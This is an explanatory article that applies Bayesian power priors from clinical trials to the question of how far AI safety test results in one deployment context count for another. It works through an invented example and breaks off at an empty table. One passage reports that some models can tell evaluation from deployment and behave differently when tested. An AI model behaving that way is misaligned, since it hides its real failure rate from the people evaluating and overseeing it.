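# Power priors as a way to decide how far an AI system's test results in one deployment context count for another

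## How far a test result in one use of an AI system counts for another

A power prior is a Bayesian method for counting earlier data towards a new estimate at a fraction of their full weight. It is used mainly in clinical trials, where results from one group of patients are only partly informative about another. AI developers face a similar problem, because they often test a system heavily in one use and then want to release it in another, for which they have few or no results. Using a power prior to decide how much the earlier safety results should count is so far only a proposal, and the evidence of how well it would work comes more from calculation than from experience.

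A deployment context is a particular use of an AI system, defined by its users, tasks, tools, permissions and surrounding software. The source context already has many test results, and the target context is the one somebody now has to judge with little evidence of its own. Borrowing means using the source results to estimate how often the system will fail in the target.

This invented example uses the same numbers throughout. A company has tested a model 2,000 times as a customer-support assistant, and 20 of those tests ended in an unsafe outcome, a failure rate of 1%. It now wants to use the same model as an agent, carrying out multi-step tasks on its own with access to company files. In that role it has run 50 tests, and 2 ended in an unsafe outcome, a failure rate of 4%. The company will deploy the agent only if there is at least a 95% probability that the agent's failure rate is below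 3%.

The failure rate is the probability that the system behaves unsafely on a task drawn from a given context. Nobody can observe it directly. The 4% is the rate observed in 50 draws, and one unsafe outcome more or fewer would have made it 6% or 2%. The rule therefore uses the probability that the failure rate is low enough, not the observed rate. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, makes the general argument with a danger threshold of 25% correct answers. A model scoring 24.9% would pass as harmless and one scoring 25.1% would count as risky, although the difference may be noise. Medical regulators know such rules well. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from the US drug regulator, expresses them as Pr(d < a) > c, where in this case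 d is the failure rate, a is 3% and c is 95%.

### From test counts to a probability

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before the tests. The likelihood is the probability of the observed results at each of those rates. The analyst multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product to total 1. This gives the posterior, the probability distribution the analyst should assign to the failure rate after the tests.

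For a failure rate θ, the likelihood of 2 failures and 48 successes is proportional to θ²(1 − θ)⁴⁸. It is highest at θ = 4%, and at both 1% and 10% it is still a little over a quarter of that maximum. The agent's results therefore fit a rate of 4% best, but they are only weak evidence against 1%.

For tests that end in pass or fail, the Beta distribution reduces all this to counting. Its two parameters can be read as counts of failures and successes. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Each unsafe outcome adds one to the first count and each safe outcome adds one to the second, and the distribution narrows as the counts grow. The agent had 2 unsafe outcomes in 50 tests, so the posterior is Beta(3, 49). Its mean is 3/52, or 5.8%, which is higher than the observed 4% because the uniform prior is equivalent to one failure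 in two imaginary tests.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend this calculation for small sets of AI tests because the usual error bars rely on a normal approximation that breaks down with so little data. For the agent's 2 failures in 50 runs, the textbook 95% interval is −1.4% to 9.4%, which includes impossible negative failure rates. The interval from Beta(3, 49) is 1.2% to 13.5%, which is appropriately wide for so few runs.

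### Ignoring the support tests, or pooling them

The company has two simple ways to treat its 2,000 support tests. It can ignore them, or it can throw them in with the agent tests as if all 2,050 came from the same context. Starting each time from Beta(1, 1):

| Tests used | Posterior | Mean failure rate | Probability that the rate is below 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only (2 unsafe of 50) | Beta(3, 49) | 5.8% | 20% |
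| Support only (20 unsafe of 2,000) | Beta(21, 1981) | 1.0% | above 99.9999% |
| All pooled (22 unsafe of 2,050) | Beta(23, 2029) | 1.1% | above 99.9999% |

If the company ignores the support tests, it can't deploy the agent, because the probability is only 20%, far below what the rule requires. Clinical statisticians treat this kind of stand-alone analysis as the reference point. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*, a simulation study, uses it with the same Beta(1, 1) priors as its "no-borrowing benchmark". Here, no result from 50 tests could have met the rule, since even 50 passes would have raised the probability to only 79%. The company would need 98 tests without a failure, and an agent with a true failure rate of 1%, as good as the support assistant appears to be, would pass all 98 only 37% of the time. Because this agent has already failed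 twice, it needs another 157 tests without a failure.

The company is also disregarding 2,000 observations of the same model, which surely count for something. The two failures do not contradict those observations, because a system that fails 1% of the time has about a 9% chance of failing at least twice in 50 tests. Ignoring the earlier results is not always the cautious choice, either. If the support assistant had failed 200 of its 2,000 tests and the agent had then passed 98 in a row, the same policy would discard evidence that the agent may fail more often than its own tests suggest.

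Pooling gives the opposite answer with near certainty. Under pooling, the agent could fail 28 of its 50 tests and still pass; only a 29th failure would bring the probability below 95%. No reasonable reviewer would release an agent that behaves unsafely more than half the time. The arithmetic is correct, but it estimates the failure rate on a mixture of tasks that is 98% customer support, and nobody plans to deploy the model on that mixture. When the agent is worse than the support assistant, pooling easily leads to a false pass, a decision that the target context is safe enough when its true failure rate is above the limit.

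The FDA describes the same effect for drugs tested in adults and then proposed for children. Without some discount, the adult results alone would typically meet the success criterion, and they would often overwhelm the children's results, whatever those were. The last two rows of the table show this pattern, as they hardly differ.

### Why borrowing is tempting

Agent tests cost more than question-and-answer tests. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) estimate that testing the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a single item costs $0.38 to $1.89 on four agent benchmarks and less than two cents on 16 of 19 non-agent benchmarks. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate websites, a run of 300 tasks with the coding agent Claude Code and the model Opus 5.5 cost $386, or about $1.29 per task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports costs of up to $2,829 for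 one run on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, and Luettgau and colleagues note that a single task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens.

Suppose the company refuses to borrow, the agent's true failure rate is 1.5%, half the limit, and the company accepts a 5% risk of error in either direction. A formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) then gives about 1,030 randomly chosen tests, which would cost some $1,300 at the *WebArena-Pro* price. In a case like this, the token bill is a weaker reason to borrow than it first appears, and good tasks are probably the scarcer resource. Bowyer and colleagues point out that specialised tests with high-quality labels often number only tens to hundreds per task, and cite a set of 510 annotated contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to make. An agent safety test needs a realistic file system, a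 plausible way for things to go wrong, and a grader who can recognise harm across a long series of actions.

Rare failures make the shortage much worse. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how many tests are needed to leave less than a 5% chance of seeing no harmful output from a system with a given failure rate. It takes 299 tests if the rate is 1%, 2,995 if it is 0.1% and 29,956 if it is 0.01%.

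Some evidence suggests that cheap tests can stand in for expensive ones. Song and colleagues predicted the scores of 14 models on four agent benchmarks from a small selection of non-agent items, with an average error below 4 percentage points and at less than 1% of the cost. But they derived the relationship from models with scores on both kinds of test, and they predicted capability, not safety. An error of that size is also too large to show whether a system meets a company's 3% limit.

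### What a transfer claim assumes

According to Kaur, anyone who applies a safety result from tests to real use assumes that there were enough tests, that the test tasks resemble real use, and that the behaviour carries over beyond the particular test items.

Whether there are enough tests is the easiest of these to check, but the raw count can overstate the evidence. Test writers tend to produce many variants of one template, and results from the same template are correlated. With 10 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, Kaur's correction divides the number of tests by 1.9, so 2,000 support tests would count as about 1,050 independent ones. That is still ample for a limit of 3%, but far too few to detect a disaster that happens once in 10,000 tasks. Even 2,000 independent tests would miss such a disaster 82% of the time.

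Resemblance is a harder problem, and running more tests of the same kind does not improve it. Suppose the model fails only on one kind of task, such as a request to tidy a folder that happens to contain salary records. If such tasks almost never occur in support tickets but come up daily for the agent, the model can pass nearly every support test and still fail often as an agent. Kaur concludes more generally that, without an assumption linking the tests to real use, a clean result places no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. That comparison covers only ordinary traffic, and deliberate attacks may well look more like the tests.

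A model's behaviour may not carry over to a new setting. It may have learned to refuse certain phrasings without learning to avoid the harm behind them, in which case the harm returns when the setting changes. Some models can also now tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the expert report chaired by Yoshua Bengio. This would make the results of both the support tests and the agent tests look better than they should, and no scheme for weighting one against the other could correct it.

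These are reasons to treat a test result as applying only to the context it came from until someone argues otherwise. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends this for studies of how AI affects human performance. It describes their findings as "informative about a specific configuration". Developers' reports similarly separate results by use. Anthropic, for instance, lists its tests of how the model Claude Mythos 5.1 handles requests separately from its tests of the model as an agent.

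### Between the two extremes

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly in order to reuse patients from earlier trials as a comparison group for a new one. In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed that the earlier study should come from the same investigators, cover similar patients and date from roughly the same period. Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020), in *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, observe that real data only occasionally meet these conditions exactly. They would discard old data where the differences are irreconcilable, and pool only where both sets come from essentially the same study, which is seldom the case. Reusing old data well can make the new trial smaller or more precise. However, *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior* notes that when old and new patients differ, reusing the old data can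 bias the estimate and produce more false positives.

The FDA guidance lists cases where companies have borrowed data from other trials or patient groups. The analysis behind Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections approved in 2022, drew on an earlier, smaller trial of the same product. Supporting analyses for two diabetes drugs used data from adults to help assess the drugs in children, after reviewers had concluded that the disease works similarly in both. Other designs share information among subgroups of patients or related forms of epilepsy. In each case, somebody had to argue from knowledge of the disease that the borrowed data were relevant.

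At least one study in AI evaluation has borrowed earlier results at a low weight. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted how often a system would succeed on a new benchmark, using a Beta prior built from public results on other benchmarks. They gave all those results together the weight of two tests, so after 31 new outcomes the prior supplied only 6.1% of the estimate. On average, starting from this prior did no better than starting from a flat guess of 50%, and predictions got clearly worse when the prior weighed as much as 32 tests. I would not read much into the first finding, because for 46 of the 79 pairs of system and benchmark the method fell back on a global average that was itself close to 50%. The second finding is a good reason to be careful about borrowing too much.

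The weight of two tests was a choice, and the company in the example also has to choose how many tests its 2,000 support tests should count as, from none to all 2,000. A power prior expresses this choice as a single number. The analyst raises the likelihood of the older data to a power between 0 and 1, in the definition that *Generalized Power Priors for Improved Bayesian Inference with Historical Data* (2025) credits to Ibrahim and Chen.

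## How a power prior discounts data

Toxicologists had a version of the company's problem decades ago. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, describe an experiment in which 4 of 50 animals exposed to a chemical develop a tumour and none of 50 unexposed animals do. On its own, that difference could be chance (p = 0.12). If the tumour hardly ever appeared in unexposed animals across a long series of earlier studies, though, four cases are worrying, and the earlier animals ought to count for something. Ibrahim and Chen proposed a general way to count them, with one number controlling how much:

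π(θ | D₀, a₀) ∝ L(θ | D₀)^a₀ × π₀(θ)

D₀ is the source data, here the company's 2,000 support tests, and L(θ | D₀) is the likelihood of their results at a failure rate of θ. The initial prior π₀ describes what the analyst believed before seeing any tests, and ∝ means "proportional to".

The exponent a₀ is the discount weight. At a₀ = 1 the formula is ordinary Bayesian updating, and the posterior from the support tests becomes the prior for the agent. At a₀ = 0 the likelihood of the support tests becomes a constant, so only the initial prior remains. A weight above 1 would make each old test count for more than a new one. *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models* (Chen and Ibrahim, 2006) calls this unnatural in most applications.

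A power between 0 and 1 flattens the likelihood without moving its peak. The support results fit a failure rate of 1% about 100 million times better than a rate of 3%. A weight of 0.15 shrinks that ratio to about 16, and a weight of 0.05 shrinks it to about 2.5, but the best-fitting rate is still 1%. Discounting therefore makes the analyst less confident in the support tests but not more pessimistic about the agent. Someone who thinks agents generally fail more often than chat assistants can't express that belief by lowering a₀, because the formula uses a single θ for both contexts.

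### Counting each test as a fraction of one

For pass/fail tests the power prior comes down to simple arithmetic. Suppose x₀ of N₀ source tests failed. Their likelihood is proportional to θ^x₀ × (1 − θ)^(N₀ − x₀), and raising it to the power a₀ multiplies both exponents by a₀. The uniform initial prior is a constant and changes nothing. If x of n target tests failed, multiplying by their likelihood adds x to the first exponent and n − x to the second. The result has the shape of a Beta distribution, whose parameters are the exponents plus one:

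Beta(1 + x + a₀x₀, 1 + (n − x) + a₀(N₀ − x₀))

*A Bayesian Bootstrap Approach for Dynamic Borrowing for Minimizing Mean Squared Error* (Wang and Tiwari, 2024) gives the same formula for clinical trials that borrow data from outside patients. Each target test adds 1 to the count of failures or passes, and each source test adds a₀. The company had 2 failures in 50 agent tests and 20 in 2,000 support tests, so the posterior is Beta(3 + 20a₀, 49 + 1980a₀).

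| Discount weight a₀ | Support tests borrowed (failures) | Posterior | Mean failure rate | 95% interval | Probability that the rate is below 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (0) | Beta(3, 49) | 5.8% | 1.2% to 13.5% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 100 (1) | Beta(4, 148) | 2.6% | 0.7% to 5.7% | 67% |
| 0.10 | 200 (2) | Beta(5, 247) | 2.0% | 0.6% to 4.0% | 87% |
| 0.15 | 300 (3) | Beta(6, 346) | 1.7% | 0.6% to 3.3% | 95% |
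| 1 | 2,000 (20) | Beta(23, 2029) | 1.1% | 0.7% to 1.6% | above 99.9999% |

The company may deploy the agent if the last column reaches 95%, which happens at a weight a₀ of about 0.147. The agent's own results are the same in every row, so the decision depends only on a₀.

Even a weight of 0.05 makes the 2,000 support tests count as 100, twice the 50 tests run on the agent, so the support results supply two thirds of the evidence. At 0.15, they supply six sevenths. At that weight, the prior alone gives a 98% probability that the agent's failure rate is below 3%, and the 50 agent tests lower that probability only to 95%. This probability under the prior alone is worth calculating for any proposed weight, because a prior that satisfies the rule by itself largely determines the decision.

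The agent tests still matter much more than they do under full pooling. At a weight of 0.15, one agent failure counts as much as nearly seven support failures. A third agent failure in the 50 tests would have lowered the probability to 90% and blocked deployment.

The initial prior has a small effect too. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* gives the formula for any starting counts. Some statisticians prefer the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), to the uniform Beta(1, 1). Using it lowers the agent-only mean from 5.8% to 4.9% and raises the probability at a weight of 0.15 from 95% to 97%. This could change the decision in a borderline case, so the company should set both the initial prior and the weight in advance.

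### Borrowed sample size

Multiplying the discount weight by the number of source tests gives the borrowed sample size, a₀N₀. Alt, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *hdbayes*, a paper on software for these methods, describe it as the number of observations the prior is "worth". This number is usually better to discuss than the weight, because "We set a₀ to 0.15" means little to a reviewer. If the company instead writes "We are proceeding as if we had run 300 more agent tests and seen 3 failures", a reviewer can dispute that claim or ask why the company doesn't just run the 300 tests. At the $1.29 per task reported for WebArena-Pro, running them would cost about $390 in tokens, though writing them would be harder.

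*From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes this measure as approximate for the wide range of models it covers. For pass/fail tests the measure is exact, but only if N₀ counts independent tests. Kaur's correction for near-duplicate tests reduced 2,000 support tests to about 1,050. With that correction, a weight of 0.15 would borrow about 158 tests instead of 300, and the probability that the failure rate is below 3% would fall from 95% to about 81%.

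Picking 300 of the support tests at random and counting those in full would give the same borrowed sample size, but the result would depend on the draw. On average the 300 would include 3 failures, but about 35% of the time they would include 4 or more, and the company would then miss its 95% threshold only because of the draw. Discounting keeps the failure rate estimated from all 2,000 tests and reduces only the confidence placed in it. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (Reznik, 2026) shows more generally that, for the same borrowed sample size, discounting the whole data set predicts new results better than using part of it in full.

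However, the borrowed tests are still support tests, so 300 of them provide no more information than 3 would about a failure that can happen only with file access.

### What borrowing does to the error

Borrowing makes an estimate steadier and pulls it towards the source. Ignoring the initial prior, the estimate at a weight of 0.15 is an average in which the agent's observed failure rate counts for one seventh and the support assistant's for six sevenths. Wang and Tiwari split the error of such an average into variance, which comes from chance in the test results, and bias, which comes from the true difference between the two groups. The typical error is the square root of the sum of the variance and the squared bias.

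Suppose first that the agent is as safe as the support assistant and both fail 1% of the time. An estimate from 50 agent tests alone then has a typical error of 1.4 percentage points. Borrowing from the assistant's results at a weight of 0.15 reduces the error to 0.3 points without adding bias.

Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 4%. The estimate with borrowing will average about 1.4%, well below a limit that the agent exceeds. Yet its typical error is 2.6 points, slightly smaller than the 2.8 points without borrowing. Borrowing does no harm by the usual standard of accuracy, because that standard treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. But they have very different consequences for a safety decision. If the true failure rate were 10%, the estimate with borrowing would still average only 2.3%, and its typical error would be much larger, at 7.7 points compared with 4.2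 without borrowing.

Running more agent tests reduces this bias, but running more support tests at a fixed weight increases it, because the support results then make up a larger share of the average.

Chen and Ibrahim's example with two AIDS trials shows how much can depend on the weight in practice. The newer trial had 183 patients and the older one 823, and both compared the drug AZT with a placebo. They estimated the drug's effect on the risk of death or progression towards AIDS, on a scale where negative numbers mean benefit:

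| Weight on the older trial | Estimated effect | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.06 | 0.38 | −0.80 to 0.70 |
| 0.415 | −0.34 | 0.20 | −0.72 to 0.04 |
| 1 | −0.38 | 0.14 | −0.65 to −0.11 |

The newer trial alone provides almost no evidence about whether AZT helped its patients, who had hereditary clotting disorders. The interval excludes zero when the older trial gets full weight, but just includes zero when its weight is 0.415. Borrowing made the estimate far more precise. Whether the estimate is also more accurate depends on whether the drug worked equally well in both groups of patients, which the narrower interval doesn't show.

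### In what sense a power prior is optimal

There are many ways to give old data partial weight, so it is fair to ask why anyone should use this one. Ibrahim, Chen and Sinha (2003), in *On Optimality Properties of the Power Prior*, gave a mathematical justification. Call the posterior that ignores the source data f₀ and the posterior that counts them in full f₁. The analyst wants a distribution g that lies between the two, and chooses it to make this sum as small as possible:

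(1 − a₀) × KL(g ‖ f₀) + a₀ × KL(g ‖ f₁)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. KL(g ‖ f) is the average of ln(g/f) over failure rates drawn from g, and it is zero only if g and f are identical. By the theorem, the sum is smallest when g is the posterior from a power prior with weight a₀, and *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* notes that no other distribution makes it as small.

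The proof starts by combining the two logarithms, which turns the sum into the average of ln(g / (f₀^(1 − a₀) × f₁^a₀)). Both f₀ and f₁ contain the initial prior and the likelihood of the target data, so the product in the denominator contains each of them once. Only f₁ contains the likelihood of the source data, so that likelihood appears to the power a₀. The product is therefore the power-prior posterior up to a constant, and the sum is smallest when g equals that posterior.

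For the company, the compromise is a weighted average of the Beta parameters. Ignoring the support tests gives Beta(3, 49), and counting them in full gives Beta(23, 2029). With a weight of 0.15, adding 85% of the first pair of parameters to 15% of the second gives Beta(6, 346), as shown in the table.

Neither f₀ nor f₁ is the truth about the agent, so the best compromise between them may not be close to the truth either. The compromise is also optimal only when distance is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Generalized Power Priors for Improved Bayesian Inference with Historical Data* argues that this divergence makes the posterior sensitive to outliers and to conflict between old and new data, and it derives alternatives from a broader family of measures.

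Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric, so the direction in which it is measured can matter a great deal. Measuring from f₀ and f₁ to g, instead of from g to each of them, makes the best compromise a mixture of 85% of the agent-only posterior and 15% of the pooled one. The mixture gives a 32% probability that the agent's failure rate is below 3%, compared with 95% for the power prior with the same weight. The mixture puts most of its probability on the support tests being irrelevant, whereas the power prior treats them as relevant but noisy. I think the mixture better represents the concern of a company that mainly worries that the two contexts have nothing in common.

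The theorem also does not determine the size of a₀. The weight is part of the sum that the analyst minimises, so each weight has its own optimal posterior, and the proof supports a company that picks 0.05 as well as one that picks 0.15. According to Reznik, the 2003 paper settled the form of borrowing and left the amount as a separate question.

### What a weight assumes about the two contexts

Chen and Ibrahim connected the weight to something easier to think about: how much failure rates, or treatment effects, vary from one context to another. They compared the power prior with a hierarchical model, which treats the true values in several contexts as draws from a common distribution. The variance of that distribution, τ², describes the heterogeneity between contexts. For normally distributed data, the two methods give the same posterior if

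a₀ = 1 / (1 + 2τ²N₀/σ₀²)

where σ₀² is the variance of a single source observation.

Under the hierarchical model, the source average differs from the target's true value for two reasons. Its sampling error has variance σ₀²/N₀, and the true values of the source and target each vary around the common mean with variance τ², which adds 2τ². A power prior has no separate term for differences between contexts, so it treats the source average as having variance σ₀²/(a₀N₀). Setting this equal to σ₀²/N₀ + 2τ² and solving for a₀ gives the formula.

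If the contexts never differ, τ² is 0 and the weight is 1. As τ² grows without limit, the weight falls towards 0. *Power priors for replication studies* finds the same correspondence when researchers combine an original experiment with an attempt to repeat it.

We can use the formula to work out what the company would be assuming. The answer is approximate, because pass/fail results are not normally distributed and the agent has so few failures, but it has the right order of magnitude. A weight of 0.15 corresponds to a τ of about 0.37 percentage points. The agent's true failure rate would then typically differ from the support assistant's by about half a point, and rarely by more than one. So to reach its 95% threshold, the company has to assume from the start that the agent's failure rate is very unlikely to be much above 2%. If it thought a difference of 3 points was typical, the corresponding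 weight would be about 0.005, and the 2,000 support tests would count as about 11 agent tests.

The formula also limits how much a larger source can contribute. With τ at 0.37 points, 2,000 support tests count as 300 agent tests, but 20,000 would count as only about 347, and no number would count as more than about 353. Chen and Ibrahim consider this limit desirable because nobody should be able to dominate the result just by collecting more old data. A fixed percentage is therefore a poor policy, since a company that always borrows at 0.15 is assuming that its contexts become more alike every time it runs more support tests.

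The match requires a known τ² and no prior information about the common mean. It also assumes that the agent is as likely to be safer than the support assistant as to be less safe. This last assumption is hard to defend for a system that has just gained access to company files.

### Several sources, or only some of the parameters

Companies often have more than one source context, and some will resemble the target more than others. Ibrahim and Chen's definition extends to this case by raising each source's likelihood to its own power and multiplying the results. For pass/fail tests, the analyst adds up the discounted counts:

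Beta(1 + x + Σ a₀ₖx₀ₖ, 1 + (n − x) + Σ a₀ₖ(N₀ₖ − x₀ₖ))

where k numbers the sources. Suppose the company had also tested the model 400 times as a coding assistant with access to files, and 12 of those tests failed. It might borrow 100 tests from customer support, at a weight of 0.05, and 100 from coding, at 0.25. The posterior is Beta(7, 245), with a mean of 2.8% and a 63% probability that the failure rate is below 3%. Borrowing all 200 from customer support would have given 87%. The total borrowed sample size is therefore not enough to describe an analysis, because it also matters which source the tests came from.

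Separate weights also make it easier to count evidence twice. If the coding and support tests share prompts, multiplying their likelihoods treats the overlap as new information. Under a hierarchical model, the weights also depend on one another. In Chen and Ibrahim's formula for several sources, adding a source changes the right weight for the others, because all of them help to estimate the same common mean. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes a method that lets the weights vary by source but draws them from a shared distribution.

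An analyst can also borrow only part of what the old data show. *The Power Prior* (Ibrahim, Chen and colleagues, 2015), a review of the method, calls this a partial borrowing power prior. The old and new data share some parameters but not others, and the old data inform only the shared ones. Researchers have used it in medical device trials to borrow results for the control device alone. The review also describes a partial discounting power prior, for models with hidden variables, which discounts the likelihood of the old data but not the distribution of the hidden variables.

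For AI tests, partial borrowing may be the more promising version. Suppose the company tests both the support assistant and the agent with ordinary requests and with manipulative ones, and models the log-odds of failure as

log-odds of failure = α + β × (1 if the request is manipulative, 0 if not)

The company could give each context its own α, the log-odds of failure on ordinary requests, and borrow only β, the extra risk from manipulation. The 2,000 support tests would then help to estimate how much manipulation raises the risk, without pulling the agent's basic failure rate towards 1%. This removes the least plausible assumption, that the two failure rates are about the same. But the company would then have to estimate α from the agent's own tests, and 50 tests with 2 failures are too few to do that well. It would also still have to assume that manipulation works about equally well on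 an assistant that answers questions and on an agent that can open files.

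## Choosing the weight before testing in the new context

The company can deploy the agent only if the discount weight is about 0.147 or higher, so anyone who chooses the weight after seeing the agent's results is also deciding whether to deploy it. The company should have fixed the weight before running the first of its 50 tests on the agent.

At a 2025 meeting, James Travis of the FDA said that deciding how much to borrow is the most difficult part of using adult results to assess drugs for children, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Workshop on the use of Bayesian statistics in clinical development* (2025). An analyst can choose the weight by asking experts how relevant the old data are, capping the number of tests to borrow, or calculating it from an assumed difference between the two contexts.

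### Judging how relevant the old tests are

Experts can use knowledge that test counts don't contain, such as the fact that the agent can delete files and the support assistant cannot. The FDA's draft guidance, which was open for comment until March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), lists what they should consider: whether the earlier study had similar patients, treatments and outcomes, whether it measured the outcome in the same way, how recent it is, and whether medical practice has changed since.

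The company could ask similar questions about its own tests. If graders judged single replies from the support assistant but whole sequences of actions from the agent, the 1% and the 4% measure different things. If the company has updated the model since the support tests, the borrowed results come from a different system.

The FDA also worries about selective borrowing. It wants drug companies to set the rules for including data before they search for sources, explain every source they left out, and report contrary evidence. It adds that a company can benefit from choosing the borrowing method before it knows the results it will borrow. An AI developer with a dozen earlier test sets could easily borrow from the one with the most favorable results, and a low discount weight would only partly correct for that.

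If experts know how two contexts differ, they can adjust the old data before discounting them. For instance, a proposed trial of a multiple sclerosis drug in children used a model of how relapse rates change with age, which made the adult data more relevant. The FDA also allows a model with an explicit bias term if there is reliable evidence of the bias's size. The company can use such a term to assume that agents fail more often than chat assistants, which it cannot do by lowering a₀.

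These questions help experts decide whether to borrow, but not how much. The FDA suggests that a formal exercise with subject experts may help settle the amount. Zocholl, Götte and colleagues (2025), in *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose‐Finding Trials*, say the degree of borrowing is usually a subjective choice based on defaults or expert opinion. They propose basing it on how similarly adults and children have reacted to other, biologically similar drugs. An AI developer could likewise check how much the failure rates of earlier models differed between support work and agent work.

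### Capping the borrowed sample size

A cap is easier to defend than a weight because it is expressed as a number of tests or patients. The best-documented example comes from paediatric extrapolation, which uses adult results to help assess a drug in children. *Pharmacometrics-Enhanced Bayesian Borrowing for Pediatric Extrapolation* (Sailer, Neubacher and colleagues, 2024) describes the DINAMO trial, the source of the FDA's example of two diabetes drugs.

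The DINAMO trial gave 157 participants aged 10 to 17 a placebo, empagliflozin or linagliptin, and measured the change in HbA1c, a marker of long-term blood sugar. The results varied much more than expected, so the trial could easily miss a real effect. The team therefore added an analysis that borrowed from 22 earlier trials, 20 of them in adults. They first used a model of each drug to predict how patients with the DINAMO participants' body weights, kidney function and other medicines would respond.

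For empagliflozin, the model's prediction was so precise that it would have counted as roughly 1,500 patients per group. Experts on the trial's steering committee limited this to 100. After feedback from the FDA, the team lowered the limit to about 52, the actual number of participants in each group.

If the company applied the FDA's limit, it could borrow at most 50 support tests, which corresponds to a weight of 0.025. The probability that the agent's failure rate is below 3% would be 47%, and the company could not deploy. But the limit would rise with each new agent test. To deploy, the company would need about 85 more agent tests without a failure, compared with 157 if it borrowed nothing.

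This cap guarantees that at least half of the evidence comes from the target data, however wrong the experts are about relevance. But it is crude because it allows as much borrowing from a barely related context as from a nearly identical one. Fifty borrowed tests could be far too many if the agent fails 10% of the time.

Even a company that sets its weight in some other way should report how much the prior contributes. The FDA recommends reporting the estimate from the prior alone and the prior's effective sample size, which is its term for the number of target patients whose data would be as informative as the prior. It also suggests comparing that number with the size of the new trial. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, notes that for a Beta prior analysts often use the sum of the two parameters as the effective sample size.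 At a weight of 0.15, that sum is 302 tests, made up of the 300 borrowed tests and the two imaginary tests in the uniform prior.

### Calculating the weight from the difference

In August 2026, Reznik derived a formula for the best weight. The formula scores a prior by how well it predicts the target tests. Before each test, the analyst's current distribution implies a probability of failure. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so confident predictions that turn out wrong are penalized most. The loss is the total penalty minus the total for predictions made with the true failure rate, averaged over possible results. It is measured in nats, and an extra nat means that the predictions gave the actual results a probability about 2.7 times lower.

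Borrowing reduces this loss because the analyst starts with a narrower prior and has less to learn. For a model with d parameters, this contributes the term −(d/2) ln a₀, which falls as the weight a₀ rises. The company is estimating only a failure rate, so d is 1.

Borrowing also has a cost, because the prior may sit in the wrong place. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes of a source test and a target test. If the source fails at rate θ₀ and the target at rate θ,

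D = θ₀ ln(θ₀/θ) + (1 − θ₀) ln((1 − θ₀)/(1 − θ))

This is how much better, on a log scale, an average source test fits the source's true rate than the target's. Over N₀ source tests the difference adds up to N₀D. Chance in the source results adds another d/2, because the rate that best fits a sample always fits it slightly better than the true rate does. The power prior multiplies the whole log-likelihood of the source by a₀, so it multiplies both costs. The part of the loss that depends on the weight is therefore

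−(d/2) ln a₀ + a₀(N₀D + d/2)

Its slope is −d/(2a₀) + N₀D + d/2. Setting the slope to zero gives the weight with the smallest loss:

a₀* = d / (2N₀D + d)

If the two contexts have the same failure rate, D is 0 and the best weight is 1. If the support assistant fails 1% of the time and the agent 2%, D is 0.0031. Then 2N₀D is about 12.5, and the best weight is 1/13.5, or 0.074.

Multiplying the weight by N₀ gives the best borrowed sample size, E*, which Reznik writes as

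1/E* = 1/N₀ + 2D/d

As N₀ grows, the first term on the right shrinks toward zero and E* approaches a ceiling of d/(2D), much like the limit in Chen and Ibrahim's formula. For rates of 1% and 2%, the ceiling is 160 tests, and the company's 2,000 support tests already count as 148. To learn much more about the agent, the company has to test the agent itself or something closer to it.

Reznik compared the formula with exact calculations for pass/fail data, using 4,096 target observations:

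| Source rate | Target rate | Source observations | Weight from the formula | Exact best weight | Loss at the best weight (nats) | Loss at full weight (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 50 | 0.108 | 0.097 | 3.26 | 6.28 |
| 30% | 50% | 200 | 0.0295 | 0.0264 | 3.22 | 17.2 |
| 30% | 50% | 1,000 | 0.0060 | 0.0054 | 3.21 | 67.4 |
| 40% | 50% | 1,000 | 0.0242 | 0.0239 | 2.56 | 17.0 |
| 45% | 50% | 1,000 | 0.0908 | 0.0895 | 1.91 | 4.84 |
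| 20% | 35% | 500 | 0.0181 | 0.0170 | 3.02 | 25.5 |

The formula's weight is too high in every row, but never by more than about 12%. By a standard approximation, ignoring the source loses about 3.9 nats in each case. Borrowing at the best weight therefore saves only 0.6 to 2 nats, while pooling adds between 1 and 64.

### The formula needs the answer

To use the formula, the company has to put in the agent's true failure rate, which is what it wants to find out. The result depends heavily on that input:

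| Agent's true failure rate | Best weight | Support tests borrowed | Ceiling | Probability that the rate is below 3%, given 2 failures in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
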